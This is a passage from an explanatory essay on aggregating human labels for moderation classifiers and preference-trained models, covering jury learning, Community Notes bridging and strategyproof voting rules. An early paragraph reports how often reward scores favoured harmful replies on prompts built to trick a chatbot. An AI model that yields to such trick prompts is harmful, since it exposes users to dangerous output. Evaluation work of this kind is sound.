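Averaging numerical ratings could avoid this outcome if people used the scale honestly and in comparable ways. For comparisons, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies correctly by average benefit when there is hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the fitted scores give the right order when the hidden differences affect every reply independently and to the same degree. That condition fits ordinary slips quite well, but not cases where a reply matters a great deal to a few people.

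The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-reply example, if 36 of the 55 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 145 to 109 and A wins with 110. Developers who collect comparisons from the public should expect organised users to discover this tactic.

The result also depends on which replies the developer includes. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates can change the scores. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of A, which everyone ranks just below A. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, A now gets 210 points and B gets 190. Everyone still ranks the original replies in the same order, but A wins because the same 55 people now rank two versions of it above B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours,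 although the developer then has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as neighbours.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, which fits a range of possible scores to each reply instead of a single score. It then calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from hidden context. They tested the method on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so values are comparable only within one version.

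Mixing the two kinds of comparison made ordinary scores more likely to favour harmful replies. The researchers tested the scores on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. Ordinary scores trained on the combined data favoured the harmful reply over a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for scores trained only on harmlessness. When the researchers ranked replies by the low end of each range, the best version reduced the rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary scores.

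### When each method is justified

| Method | When it is justified | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Labellers would agree on reflection, or the community has chosen to decide by majority | The same people keep losing votes on one subject |
| Dawid and Skene's weights | Labellers vary in care, and the question has a right answer | Labellers with low scores agree with one another more often than chance would predict |
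| Correction for error rates | A random sample has shown how often users miss violations and flag acceptable posts | Corrected estimates don't match a sample of one kind of violation |
| Pooled comparisons | People mostly want the same thing, or the developer wants a compromise | Adding a paraphrase changes the winner, or r² falls when groups are combined |

A community can reasonably settle a disputed norm by majority vote. The label then records a decision, and the people who lost the vote haven't made a mistake, so a developer shouldn't lower their reliability scores or count their later flags as noise. Dawid and Skene's weights can't be justified this way for a disputed norm, because the community never agreed to give some members' opinions more weight than others'.

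The developer can easily check for misuse of those weights by testing whether labellers' apparent mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. In the example with 100 posts, the two newcomers each had an estimated false alarm rate of 22% on the 90 posts that the majority accepted. If their mistakes were independent, they would have both flagged about four of those posts (0.22 × 0.22 × 90), but they both flagged 20. Either a different norm or a shared misunderstanding of the instructions could produce that overlap, so the developer should ask the newcomers for their reasons. If they understood the question, the developer can stop estimating their reliability and report the two groups' verdicts separately. Another option is bridging, which gives weight to judgements shared by people who usually disagree.

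## Predicting each labeller instead of one verdict

Developers can train a classifier to predict how people's labels will divide, or how each person would judge a new post. They can then combine the predictions, rather than combining the labels before training. This keeps the minority judgements that a majority vote removes. It also lets a forum change whose judgement counts without collecting new labels. However, it requires more labels from each person, and some versions also need personal information about them.

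### From shares to separate predictions

The simplest alternative to a single label is the share of labellers who chose each answer. Suppose a share q of labellers called a post abuse and the classifier predicts a share p. Training then reduces the penalty

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. If two of three labellers called a post abuse, the classifier learns to answer 67%, whereas a majority label would push it towards 100%. The developer doesn't need to know who gave which label. But the prediction shows only how many people would object. In the earlier example of a joke about a wheelchair user, a forecast that 23% of readers would object doesn't reveal that 80% of disabled readers would.

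To find out who objects, a developer can give the classifier one output per labeller. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do this. An ensemble trains a separate model for each person. A multi-label model is a single model that produces one probability for each person. A multitask model shares the part that processes the text but trains a separate final layer for each person.

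Separate models for each labeller quickly take up a lot of storage. One of the datasets, of social media posts in Nigerian Pidgin, had 11 labellers, so an ensemble would need 11 copies of a 2.24-gigabyte model. The models would also vary in quality, because one person had labelled 7,982 posts and another only 676. A forum with thousands of members would have far more people who had labelled only a few posts.

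### Grouping labellers who agree

Belay and colleagues propose predicting groups of like-minded labellers instead. The method needs only an anonymous identifier for each person, and works as follows:

1. For each pair of people, take the posts that both labelled and calculate how much they agree beyond chance.
2. Use a standard clustering algorithm to put people who agree often into the same group.
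3. Give each post one label per group, usually by majority vote within the group.
4. Train a model to predict each group's label, and take a majority vote of the predictions.

The researchers set the number of groups to the smallest number of labels on any post, which was usually three. The 11 Nigerian Pidgin labellers formed two groups of three and one of five.

The study covered 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, with labels for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. In 25 of these datasets the same few people had labelled every post, so each person became a separate group, and clustering made a difference only in the other 15. The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each category, then averages those scores. Across those 15 datasets, multitask models of groups scored 64.1 on average, compared with 57.2 for multitask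 models of individuals and 52.7 for models trained on majority labels.

Two datasets account for much of that gain. The majority-label models scored 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese, about what a program would score by always giving the most common answer. The multitask models of individuals did little better, at 25.1 and 32.9. These models had apparently learned almost nothing, perhaps because the researchers used the same training settings throughout. Without the two datasets, the group models' advantage falls from 6.9 points to 2.8 over the models of individuals, and from 11.4 to 7.4 over the majority-label models.

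The scores also measure agreement with the majority's label, so they are evidence that grouping labellers helps to predict the majority view, but they don't show whether it preserves other views. The vote in the fourth step could still overrule a minority group every time. A forum that wants to know what such a group thinks should skip that vote and report each group's predicted verdict. It should also ask some of the group's members for their reasons, to rule out that they misread the instructions in the same way.

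### How jury learning reaches a verdict

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) modelled every labeller individually, so that a developer could choose which of them would decide. Their dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 labellers. Each labeller had rated at least 20 comments. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

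The model resembles software that recommends films. A language model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and the system learns another list for each labeller and for each group they belong to, such as women or conservatives. A neural network combines these lists to predict the labeller's rating. The group lists let the model use ratings from similar people when someone has rated few comments, while the labeller's own list captures how they differ from the group. A film recommender can usually use other viewers' ratings of a film, but this model has to predict ratings of comments that nobody has rated.

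To get a verdict on a new post, the system takes four steps:

1. The developer assigns the seats on a jury, for example eight for disabled readers and four for other readers.
2. The model predicts how every labeller would rate the post.
3. The system fills the seats by drawing people at random from the right groups, then averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages.

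Statisticians call the result a median of means. A few bad predictions or an unusual draw will affect only some of the juries, so they barely change the median, but an error that affects most of the predictions will change it, however many juries the system draws.

Repeating the draw is useful even if every prediction is correct. Suppose the jury of eight disabled readers and four others votes on the wheelchair joke, which 80% of disabled readers and 20% of the others consider a violation. About 70% of such juries would vote to remove it, 11% would vote to keep it, and 19% would tie. The outcome from a single jury would depend partly on who was drawn, but the median jury would remove the joke. The system also reports how the juries split, so a forum could send closely divided cases to a moderator.

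The developer can then ask how different the jury would have to be to reverse the verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats for group k, and sₖ the average rating that the model predicts for that group. The system looks for a new allocation p*ₖ that makes

Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

as small as possible, while still filling 12 seats and moving the average rating, Σ p*ₖsₖ / 12, to the other side of the threshold. Squaring the changes favours small adjustments to several groups over a large change to one.

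A jury with one disabled member would leave the joke up, because on average only 25% of such a jury would object. Reversing the verdict would take seven disabled members, so six seats would have to change. If the jury already had six disabled members and ties left posts up, changing one seat would be enough. The search therefore shows whether a verdict depends heavily on the makeup of the jury.

The allocation of seats can also depend on the subject. In one of the paper's examples, a news-sharing site reserves four of the 12 seats for people the article concerns, such as women for an article about women's rights.

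### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. Each moderator read sample comments and divided a jury's 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 juries because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

The share of non-White members on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that among the original labellers, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten of the 16 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. But the form may have influenced them, because it listed seven options for race. A moderator who spread the 12 seats evenly across those options would have given about ten to people who weren't White.

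On average, a jury's verdict differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two labellers had disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. The jury model also predicted individual jurors' labels more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 points on the five-point scale against the standard classifier's 1.05.

The two systems differ even when the people are the same, so choosing different people doesn't fully explain the 13.6%. On comments that ten people had rated, the jury model missed the average of those ten ratings by 0.27 points and the standard classifier missed the average label by 0.41. Some verdicts may have changed because the jury model was more accurate. To measure the effect of the moderators' choices alone, the researchers would have needed to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original labellers,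 using the same model for both.

Jury learning dates from 2022, and newer systems have improved on parts of it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that trained about twice as fast as jury learning. It performed about as well on politeness and toxicity, and clearly better on safety ratings, where labellers agreed less. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury that regularly adds new labellers and drops those who joined earliest.

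### How well models predict individuals

This approach depends on predicting individual people accurately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 15 teams tested systems on four datasets with disputed labels. Teams could predict the share of people who chose each answer, each person's answer, or both. The three systems that did best overall on shares predicted each person's answer first and then added up the predictions.

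The dataset most like a forum contained 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, which 506 people had labelled as ironic or not. Always predicting the most common answer was wrong for 31.6% of individual labels. The winning system was wrong for 28.9%, and no other system did significantly better than the most common answer. Predicting the share of labellers who gave each answer was easier, and most teams beat the simple baseline. One system that tied for first place on this task used no information about the labellers. A forum that needs only the share may gain little from modelling labellers individually when hundreds of people have each labelled a small part of the data.

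Models did much better when they had to predict the labels of only four people, who had labelled nearly everything. On a set of questions about whether one sentence followed from another, the best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for always guessing the most common answer. But these labellers had also explained their answers in writing, and the leading systems used those explanations.

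The overall winner put as many of a person's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a similar method with ten examples per person. The winner found that earlier labels improved its predictions substantially, while demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, which used an older kind of language model, found that nationality and ethnicity did help.

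In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They trained language models on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Including each person's age, gender, race and education improved the models' predictions, but including an identifier for each person improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made little difference. Demographics had helped mostly with people whose combination of details was unusual, because the models could use that combination to identify them. When the researchers tested the models on people who weren't in the training data, demographics gave no meaningful improvement over the text alone.

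Verdicts on new posts can be even harder to predict than verdicts from new people. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) studied a Reddit community where people post about a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They tried to predict 210,000 verdicts from about 13,000 users, representing most users by their comments elsewhere in the community. When the training data included other users' verdicts on the same post, the best model was right 86% of the time, even for users it had never seen. On new posts, the models were right only 66.5% to 69.6% of the time, less than the 71% they would have reached by always answering that the person had done nothing wrong.

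The models did score slightly above the baseline on macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict more weight. They had also read only the titles of the posts. Still, a forum mostly has to judge new posts, so the 86% is a poor guide to how such a model would perform there. Jury learning was tested more strictly, on comments that were entirely new to it, and its average error for individual ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier.

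### Objections to predicted labellers

Many forum members will have too few labels to model. Even 20 labels per person, the minimum in Gordon and colleagues' dataset, may be too few when violations are rare. If 7% of posts are violations, 20 random posts will contain 1.4 violations on average, and 23% of people will see none. Using labels from similar people helps, but Gordon and colleagues warn that the model may rely on them too heavily and erase an unusual person's views. A forum could learn more from each label by asking people about posts that divide opinion. More labels aren't a complete solution, since users in the Reddit study with more verdicts in the training data were only slightly easier to predict (a correlation of about 0.2).

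Assigning seats by group can also suggest that everyone in a group thinks alike. Gordon and colleagues reply that their model predicts individuals, and their results support this. A version given only people's groups had an average error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61. Their interface also shows where each juror stands among the other members of the group. But the final verdict still doesn't show divisions within a group. If a fifth of disabled readers see no violation in the joke, reserving eight seats for disabled readers will usually leave that fifth outvoted. In narrow groups, a few people have to represent the whole group. For example, only 54 of the 11,262 labellers in the test data were Hispanic conservative men.

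Reserving jury seats also requires people to disclose private traits such as disability or sexual orientation, which could leak. Prediction rarely needs this information, since the evidence above suggests that people's earlier labels are more useful. A forum could instead assign seats to groups of people who label alike, which requires only anonymous identifiers. But then it couldn't guarantee seats for disabled readers, because it wouldn't know who they were. A reasonable compromise is to ask only about traits that have reserved seats, and to make answering voluntary.

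A model of someone's judgements raises privacy concerns even if it uses no demographic data. Plepi and colleagues warn that others could use such models to profile people's views and discriminate against them. They recommend telling people how a system uses their data and letting them opt out of automated decisions that depend on it.

The last objection is that a developer still picks the jury and can exclude a group or choose people who share the developer's views. Gordon and colleagues accept this. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, letting those affected challenge it, and offering a public version of the tool so that anyone can try other juries. They also insist the organisation remains responsible for the verdicts. These measures make the choice easier to criticise, but they don't settle who deserves to be on the jury. A dishonest developer could even use the search for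 the smallest change that reverses a verdict to find a respectable-looking jury that gives the desired answer. A forum can guard against this by fixing the jury's composition before anyone sees the verdicts.

### Checking the predictions

An average error can hide large differences between groups, so Gordon and colleagues reported errors for each group separately:

| Labellers | Standard classifier's average error | Jury model's average error |
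|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier's error was 35% higher for Black labellers than for Asian ones. The jury model reduced that gap to about 5%.

Developers should also measure a model's accuracy for each person, with a separate figure for posts where that person disagrees with the majority. The five labellers from the previous section, three regulars and two newcomers, agree on 80 of 100 posts but not on 20 posts of rough teasing, which only the newcomers call abuse. A model that predicted the regulars' labels for everyone would be right 92% of the time overall and 80% of the time for the newcomers, but wrong about the newcomers on all 20 disputed posts. Developers should compare the model's accuracy on such posts with that of a model that sees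 only the text. Accuracy on the remaining posts matters too, because a model could exaggerate how often someone dissents.

The test posts should be new to the model, as the Reddit results show. If the forum plans to predict the labels of people who haven't labelled anything yet, it also needs to test the model on people who weren't in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that their competition didn't do this.

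Accuracy estimates for one person are often imprecise. If the model predicts 16 of someone's 20 test labels correctly, its true accuracy for that person could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. People's labelling mistakes also limit the score. If someone mislabels 5.3% of posts by accident, a model that always predicted their considered judgement correctly would match only about 95% of their labels.

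Removing the people the model predicts badly could, like filtering by agreement, remove the dissent the jury was meant to include. The forum can instead ask those people for more labels or have them judge disputed posts themselves.

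## Handling partisan and coordinated flagging

The methods so far assume that a label shows what somebody honestly thinks, even if they misread the post or hold an unusual norm. But some people flag posts that they know break no rule, because they want the post or its author off the forum. A system that learns from those flags will tend to remove posts by the people whose opponents are best organised.

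### Flags that serve another purpose

Members of one faction may flag the other faction's posts, sometimes sincerely, since people flag criticism of their own side more readily than criticism of the other. People may also flag someone's posts to retaliate for an earlier report. Organised flagging can do more damage to a single post, because most posts get few flags. At the rates assumed earlier, an abusive post with 500 readers gets about ten flags and an acceptable one gets 0.5 on average. If 30 people answer a call to flag the acceptable post, it will have about three times as many flags as the abusive one.

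One well-documented campaign involved ratings instead of flags. In the Community Notes system on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if the system classes it as helpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that reached this status in about three hours. The account it corrected then asked its Telegram channel's 160,000 or more subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Reporters found at least twenty other cases of this channel or another urging subscribers to rate notes.

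The campaign may have caused the change, but X keeps counting ratings after it displays a note, and notes often lose their status anyway. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed up to mid-2024 later disappeared. Once a note was visible, people who usually agreed with its writer became more supportive and people who usually disagreed became more negative. A campaign could produce that pattern, but so could partisans seeing the note for the first time.

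People also misuse reports to get accounts taken down. In *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed an organisation that helps owners of credible accounts regain them after such takedowns.

Developers can look for signs of coordination, such as flags that arrive within minutes of each other, give reasons in the same words, or come from accounts that had never opened the thread before. Another sign is that two members flag the same posts more often than they would by choosing independently. Suppose each flags 50 of the forum's 700 weekly violations. Independent choices would give them about 3.6 posts in common (50 × 50 / 700), so an overlap of 25 would be suspicious. A sign of retaliation is that one member flags mostly one author's posts, starting soon after that author reported the member.

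Honest flags can show the same signs. Two members may read the same threads, and a worried reader may alert friends to a real threat. A forum should therefore treat the signs as a reason to check, for example by asking a random sample of members who haven't flagged the post. X has similar defences. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), it looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together, predicts which notes are likely to change status, and gathers more ratings before settling the status of a note provisionally rated helpful.

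### How bridging works

Bridging makes one faction's votes less useful by giving weight to judgements shared by people who usually disagree. Community Notes does this by predicting how each rater will rate each note:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The overall mean μ measures how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater's intercept iᵤ measures how lenient that rater is, and the note's intercept iₙ measures how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive when they have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

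The system has no labels for which camp a rater belongs to. It fits all these values to the ratings together, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar factors. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high intercept only if it has more approval than the raters' leniency and viewpoints would predict, which usually requires approval from both sides.

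According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the basic rule is to display a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. X has added rules for particular cases. One, documented in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), rejects a note as unhelpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither side's average rating exceeds 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3.

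Suppose one camp makes up 75% of raters, and two notes receive these ratings:

| | Approval in larger camp | Approval in smaller camp | Plain average | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note one | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 45% |
| Note two | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A plain average prefers note one. To see what bridging prefers, suppose all raters are equally lenient, the larger camp has a factor of 1 and the smaller camp has a factor of −1. Ignoring the penalties, note one must satisfy

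μ + iₙ + fₙ = 0.80 and μ + iₙ − fₙ = 0.10

so μ + iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0.35. For note two, μ + iₙ = 0.60 and fₙ = 0. If μ is 0.15, the notes' intercepts are 0.30 and 0.45, and only note two passes the threshold of 0.4. The sizes of the camps make no difference here. The larger camp could be 95% of raters and note one would still fail.

This result depends on the camps being equally far from zero. If the model gave the larger camp a factor of 0.5 and the smaller camp −1.5, note one's μ + iₙ would be 0.625, the same as its plain average, and note one would rank above note two. When each camp has partisan notes of its own, the heavy penalty on intercepts discourages such unequal factors, because they would give one camp's notes high intercepts and the other's low ones. The penalty would discourage them less if nearly all the partisan notes favoured the larger camp.

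### What bridging has achieved on X

Most notes never reach the public. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million notes from the system's first four years. Only 8.3% had reached helpful status, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one displayed. The post with the most proposed notes had 90, none of which had reached helpful status. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes reaching this status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. They also cite a figure of about 6% for Meta, which has replaced third-party fact-checkers with a similar system in the United States.

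A low share doesn't prove that bridging rejects good notes, since volunteers also write poor ones, and some write only that no note is needed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It found that 74% of the accurate notes in its sample weren't shown to users, although it is a campaign group and chose the sample itself.

Notes also arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues put the average delay at 26 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes take an average of 21.7 hours to reach helpful status after they are written, but the median is 6.2 hours, so a minority of very slow notes raises the average. Bridging accounts for only part of the delay. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before it received a verdict.

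Displayed notes reduce the spread of a post. Mohammadi and colleagues review experiments in which people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts, and another study in which reposts fell by nearly half. In that study, however, notes took 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halves the spread from then on, it reduces the total audience by only about a tenth. Notes also don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared posts with displayed notes to similar posts whose notes X never displayed, and found no detectable effect.

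Sparse ratings are probably one reason good notes fail. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings about as sparse as X's, it suppressed more than 40% in every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. They also found that a small minority of hostile raters could suppress many more helpful notes. The simulations can't show how often this happens on X, which has defences that the basic algorithm lacks.

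Reusing earlier decisions could save some of the raters' work. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) took 340 claims that notes on X had corrected and found at least one matching post on Bluesky for 140 of them. Nearly half of the 916 matching posts appeared after a helpful note already existed. But when they automated the matching, only 72.6% of the matches were correct. A forum could likewise apply its verdict on a post to near-copies, if somebody checked that the context was the same.

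A forum that uses bridging to choose training labels can tolerate a day's delay better than X can, because it doesn't need the labels until the classifier's next round of training. Moderators would still have to deal with urgent posts, such as threats, before the camps had finished rating them.

### Wrongs that only a minority recognises

Bridging has a serious weakness as a way to learn norms, because if only a minority recognises a kind of post as wrong, that judgement won't gain support across camps. In the earlier example of the joke about a wheelchair user, 80% of disabled readers and 20% of other readers object. If the model treated these groups as opposing camps, the average would be 50%. With μ at 0.15, the intercept for "violation" would be 0.35, just below the threshold.

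The model probably wouldn't find those camps, because X's version has a single scale, which tends to reflect whichever division explains the most ratings. If a forum's main division is political and disabled readers make up 5% of each side, then 23% of each side would object to the joke and the intercept would be only 0.08. Bridging protects a minority only if the model has learned the division between that minority and the majority, so here it would give disabled readers no more influence than a plain vote does.

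A defender of bridging can reply that a lack of agreement between the camps doesn't have to count as approval. Community Notes keeps notes that lack agreement in a separate category from notes that both sides reject. A forum could likewise train its classifier only on posts that both camps condemn or both accept, and send the rest to a jury with seats reserved for the people affected. This avoids teaching the classifier that the joke is acceptable, but the joke stays up until the jury decides, and that delay favors the people who like it.

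The forum could also ask both camps whether they accept a general rule, then let moderators apply it to the posts that divide them. It would need to ask before a particular case had divided people.

Minorities can also persuade others. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), 893 people wrote notes on political posts and revised them after feedback from GPT-4. Among those who engaged with the feedback, counterarguments were the most likely to produce a note that Democrats and Republicans rated as more helpful. However, people were less likely to engage with counterarguments than with other feedback. Persuasion may also be easier for notes than for norms, because a good source can settle a factual dispute but not how much an insult matters.

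These replies show how to limit the damage, but each depends on something besides bridging, such as a jury or a moderator. Bridging therefore works best for the factional disputes it was designed for, where the main danger is that the larger side will silence the smaller one.

### Giving some reporters more weight

A forum can also weigh flags by who sent them. The simplest way is to keep a record of how often moderators uphold each member's flags. Someone with few flags needs cautious treatment, so the forum can start every member at the average and let the record gradually take over. On the example forum, 56% of flags are correct. If the starting value counts as much as ten flags, a member's score is

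(upheld flags + 5.6) / (all flags + 10)

A member with three of four flags upheld scores 61%, while one with 75 of 100 upheld scores 73%, although both have been right three-quarters of the time. A new account scores 56%, so a campaigner gains nothing by replacing an old account that scores above average with a new one. The forum should keep separate records for different subjects, because someone may report spam accurately but flag every political opponent.

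Community Notes judges its raters against the final status of the notes they rate. An older version of its *Contributor scores* rules included a person's ratings in a second round of scoring only if they had made at least ten ratings and had a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. Since a note's status depends on agreement across camps, a partisan can't earn a good score just by agreeing with a large faction. But like the statistical reliability weights described earlier, this filter can penalise people who consistently hold a minority view. It also works only if most raters are honest. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, it stopped removing hostile raters once there were enough of them to shift the consensus it used as its standard.

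Under Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator grants "trusted flagger" status to organisations that are expert in some kind of illegal content, independent of the platforms, and accurate and objective in the notices they submit. Platforms must deal with their notices first. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the status of any that submit imprecise or poorly supported notices. Article 23 applies to anyone who submits notices. It requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones and, if they continue, to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period.

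Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers in late 2025, when 46 organisations had the status. One organisation had spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time on its application. The status brought no extra money, so staff fitted the additional reporting work around their other duties. One platform accepted at most ten links at a time, through a page that stayed open for only an hour. Another organisation had sent dozens of reports but could find perhaps fewer than ten in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

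The interviews covered only organisations that volunteered, and the researchers didn't speak to platforms or regulators, so the problems may be more or less common elsewhere. The interviews still suggest that formal priority helps little if platforms make reporting slow. An expensive application process also favours causes that already have well-funded organisations.

Trusted flaggers report illegal content, but a forum's norms cover much more than the law. A forum could still borrow the idea by recognising groups of members with relevant knowledge, such as a disability group that can explain coded insults. Article 22 gives trusted flaggers' reports priority without deciding their outcome. A forum would be wise to keep the same limit, because a recognised group that can remove posts directly will attract people who want that power.

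### Rules that reward honest labels

Developers can combine labels using a rule that gives labellers no reason to lie, instead of trying to catch dishonest ones. Social choice theory calls a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their views. Majority vote on a single yes-or-no verdict meets this standard, because someone who considers a post a violation can't make that verdict more likely by voting "acceptable". Averages are easier to manipulate. If four people rate a post's severity as 1, 1, 2 and 2 and a fifth thinks it deserves 3, the average is 1.8, but the fifth person can raise it to 2.0 by answering 4. The median is 2 in both cases.

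Manipulation is harder to prevent when there are three or more options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for choosing among them can be manipulated unless one fixed person always decides, provided that the rule does not involve chance, can select any of the options and allows people to rank them in any order.

A system can remove the incentive to answer dishonestly by drawing one person at random and following that person's judgement, a rule called random dictatorship. If the draw picks you, an honest answer gets you the result you want, and if it doesn't, your answer has no effect. The rule is also unanimous, meaning that when everyone agrees, it selects what they all want. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, for AI systems trained on people's preferences,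 random dictatorship and voting separately on each decision the system will face each have both properties. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

A classifier uses labels on old posts to judge new ones, which makes it difficult to vote on each decision separately. A member could label mild criticism as abuse, even if the vote on that post was already lost, to try to make the classifier stricter with similar posts. Random dictatorship avoids this if the system picks one person at random and follows all of that person's judgements. For a chatbot, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected benefit as the random draw, or arbitrarily close to it, without following just one person's preferences.

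If a forum drew a new person to judge each post, it would remove the wheelchair joke 23% of the time. Disabled readers' view would sometimes prevail instead of never, but two identical jokes could get different verdicts, and one person's mistake would decide a case. Few members would accept this way of moderating.

Drawing a panel at random and taking a majority vote keeps much of the protection against campaigns. Suppose 10% of members belong to a campaign. If anyone can vote, the campaigners may easily outnumber the few others who bother to. On a random panel of nine where everyone takes part, they would have a majority only about 0.09% of the time. If the campaigners always answer but only a fifth of the others do, campaigners make up 36% of respondents and would have a majority on about 18% of panels. The forum therefore needs to remind or pay the people it has drawn, rather than fill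 their seats with whoever answers first.

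## Fitting the system to one community's norms

A forum may have honest labels but too few to train a classifier, and a classifier trained elsewhere would enforce other forums' norms. To fit a system to the forum, its developer can train it on posts that the forum's moderators have removed, use labels from similar forums, write the forum's rules into a language model's instructions, or have a model learn from what the community sanctions.

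### Why the same sentence gets different verdicts

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, measured how differently Reddit communities treat the same words. They trained a separate classifier on each community's removals from 2016–17, splitting every comment into two pieces so that the classifier learned to score short phrases as well as whole comments. A phrase scores near 1 if moderators usually removed comments like it and near 0 if they usually left them up.

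| Phrase | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "do you speak english" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| "Tesla" | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "holy shit" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| "Asian man" | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The same words can mean different things on different forums. On the politics forum, people asked "do you speak english" to accuse each other of being Russian spies. Forums also differ in subject, which may be why "Tesla" counted against a comment about games or history, and in how much swearing they tolerate.

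The last row probably doesn't reflect a norm, since a games forum is unlikely to ban any mention of Asian men. Perhaps the phrase often appeared in racist comments there. A classifier that learned this association could remove harmless comments about Asian men, so developers should check such scores before using it.

### Training on the forum's own removals

Kim and colleagues also compared several ways to predict removals in 97 communities, using 100 comments from each. They scored each method by F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

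| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model, trained on the community's own removals | 0.81 |
| BERT trained on removals from 60 communities, without their names | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT, given the community's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, given its name and rules | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 |

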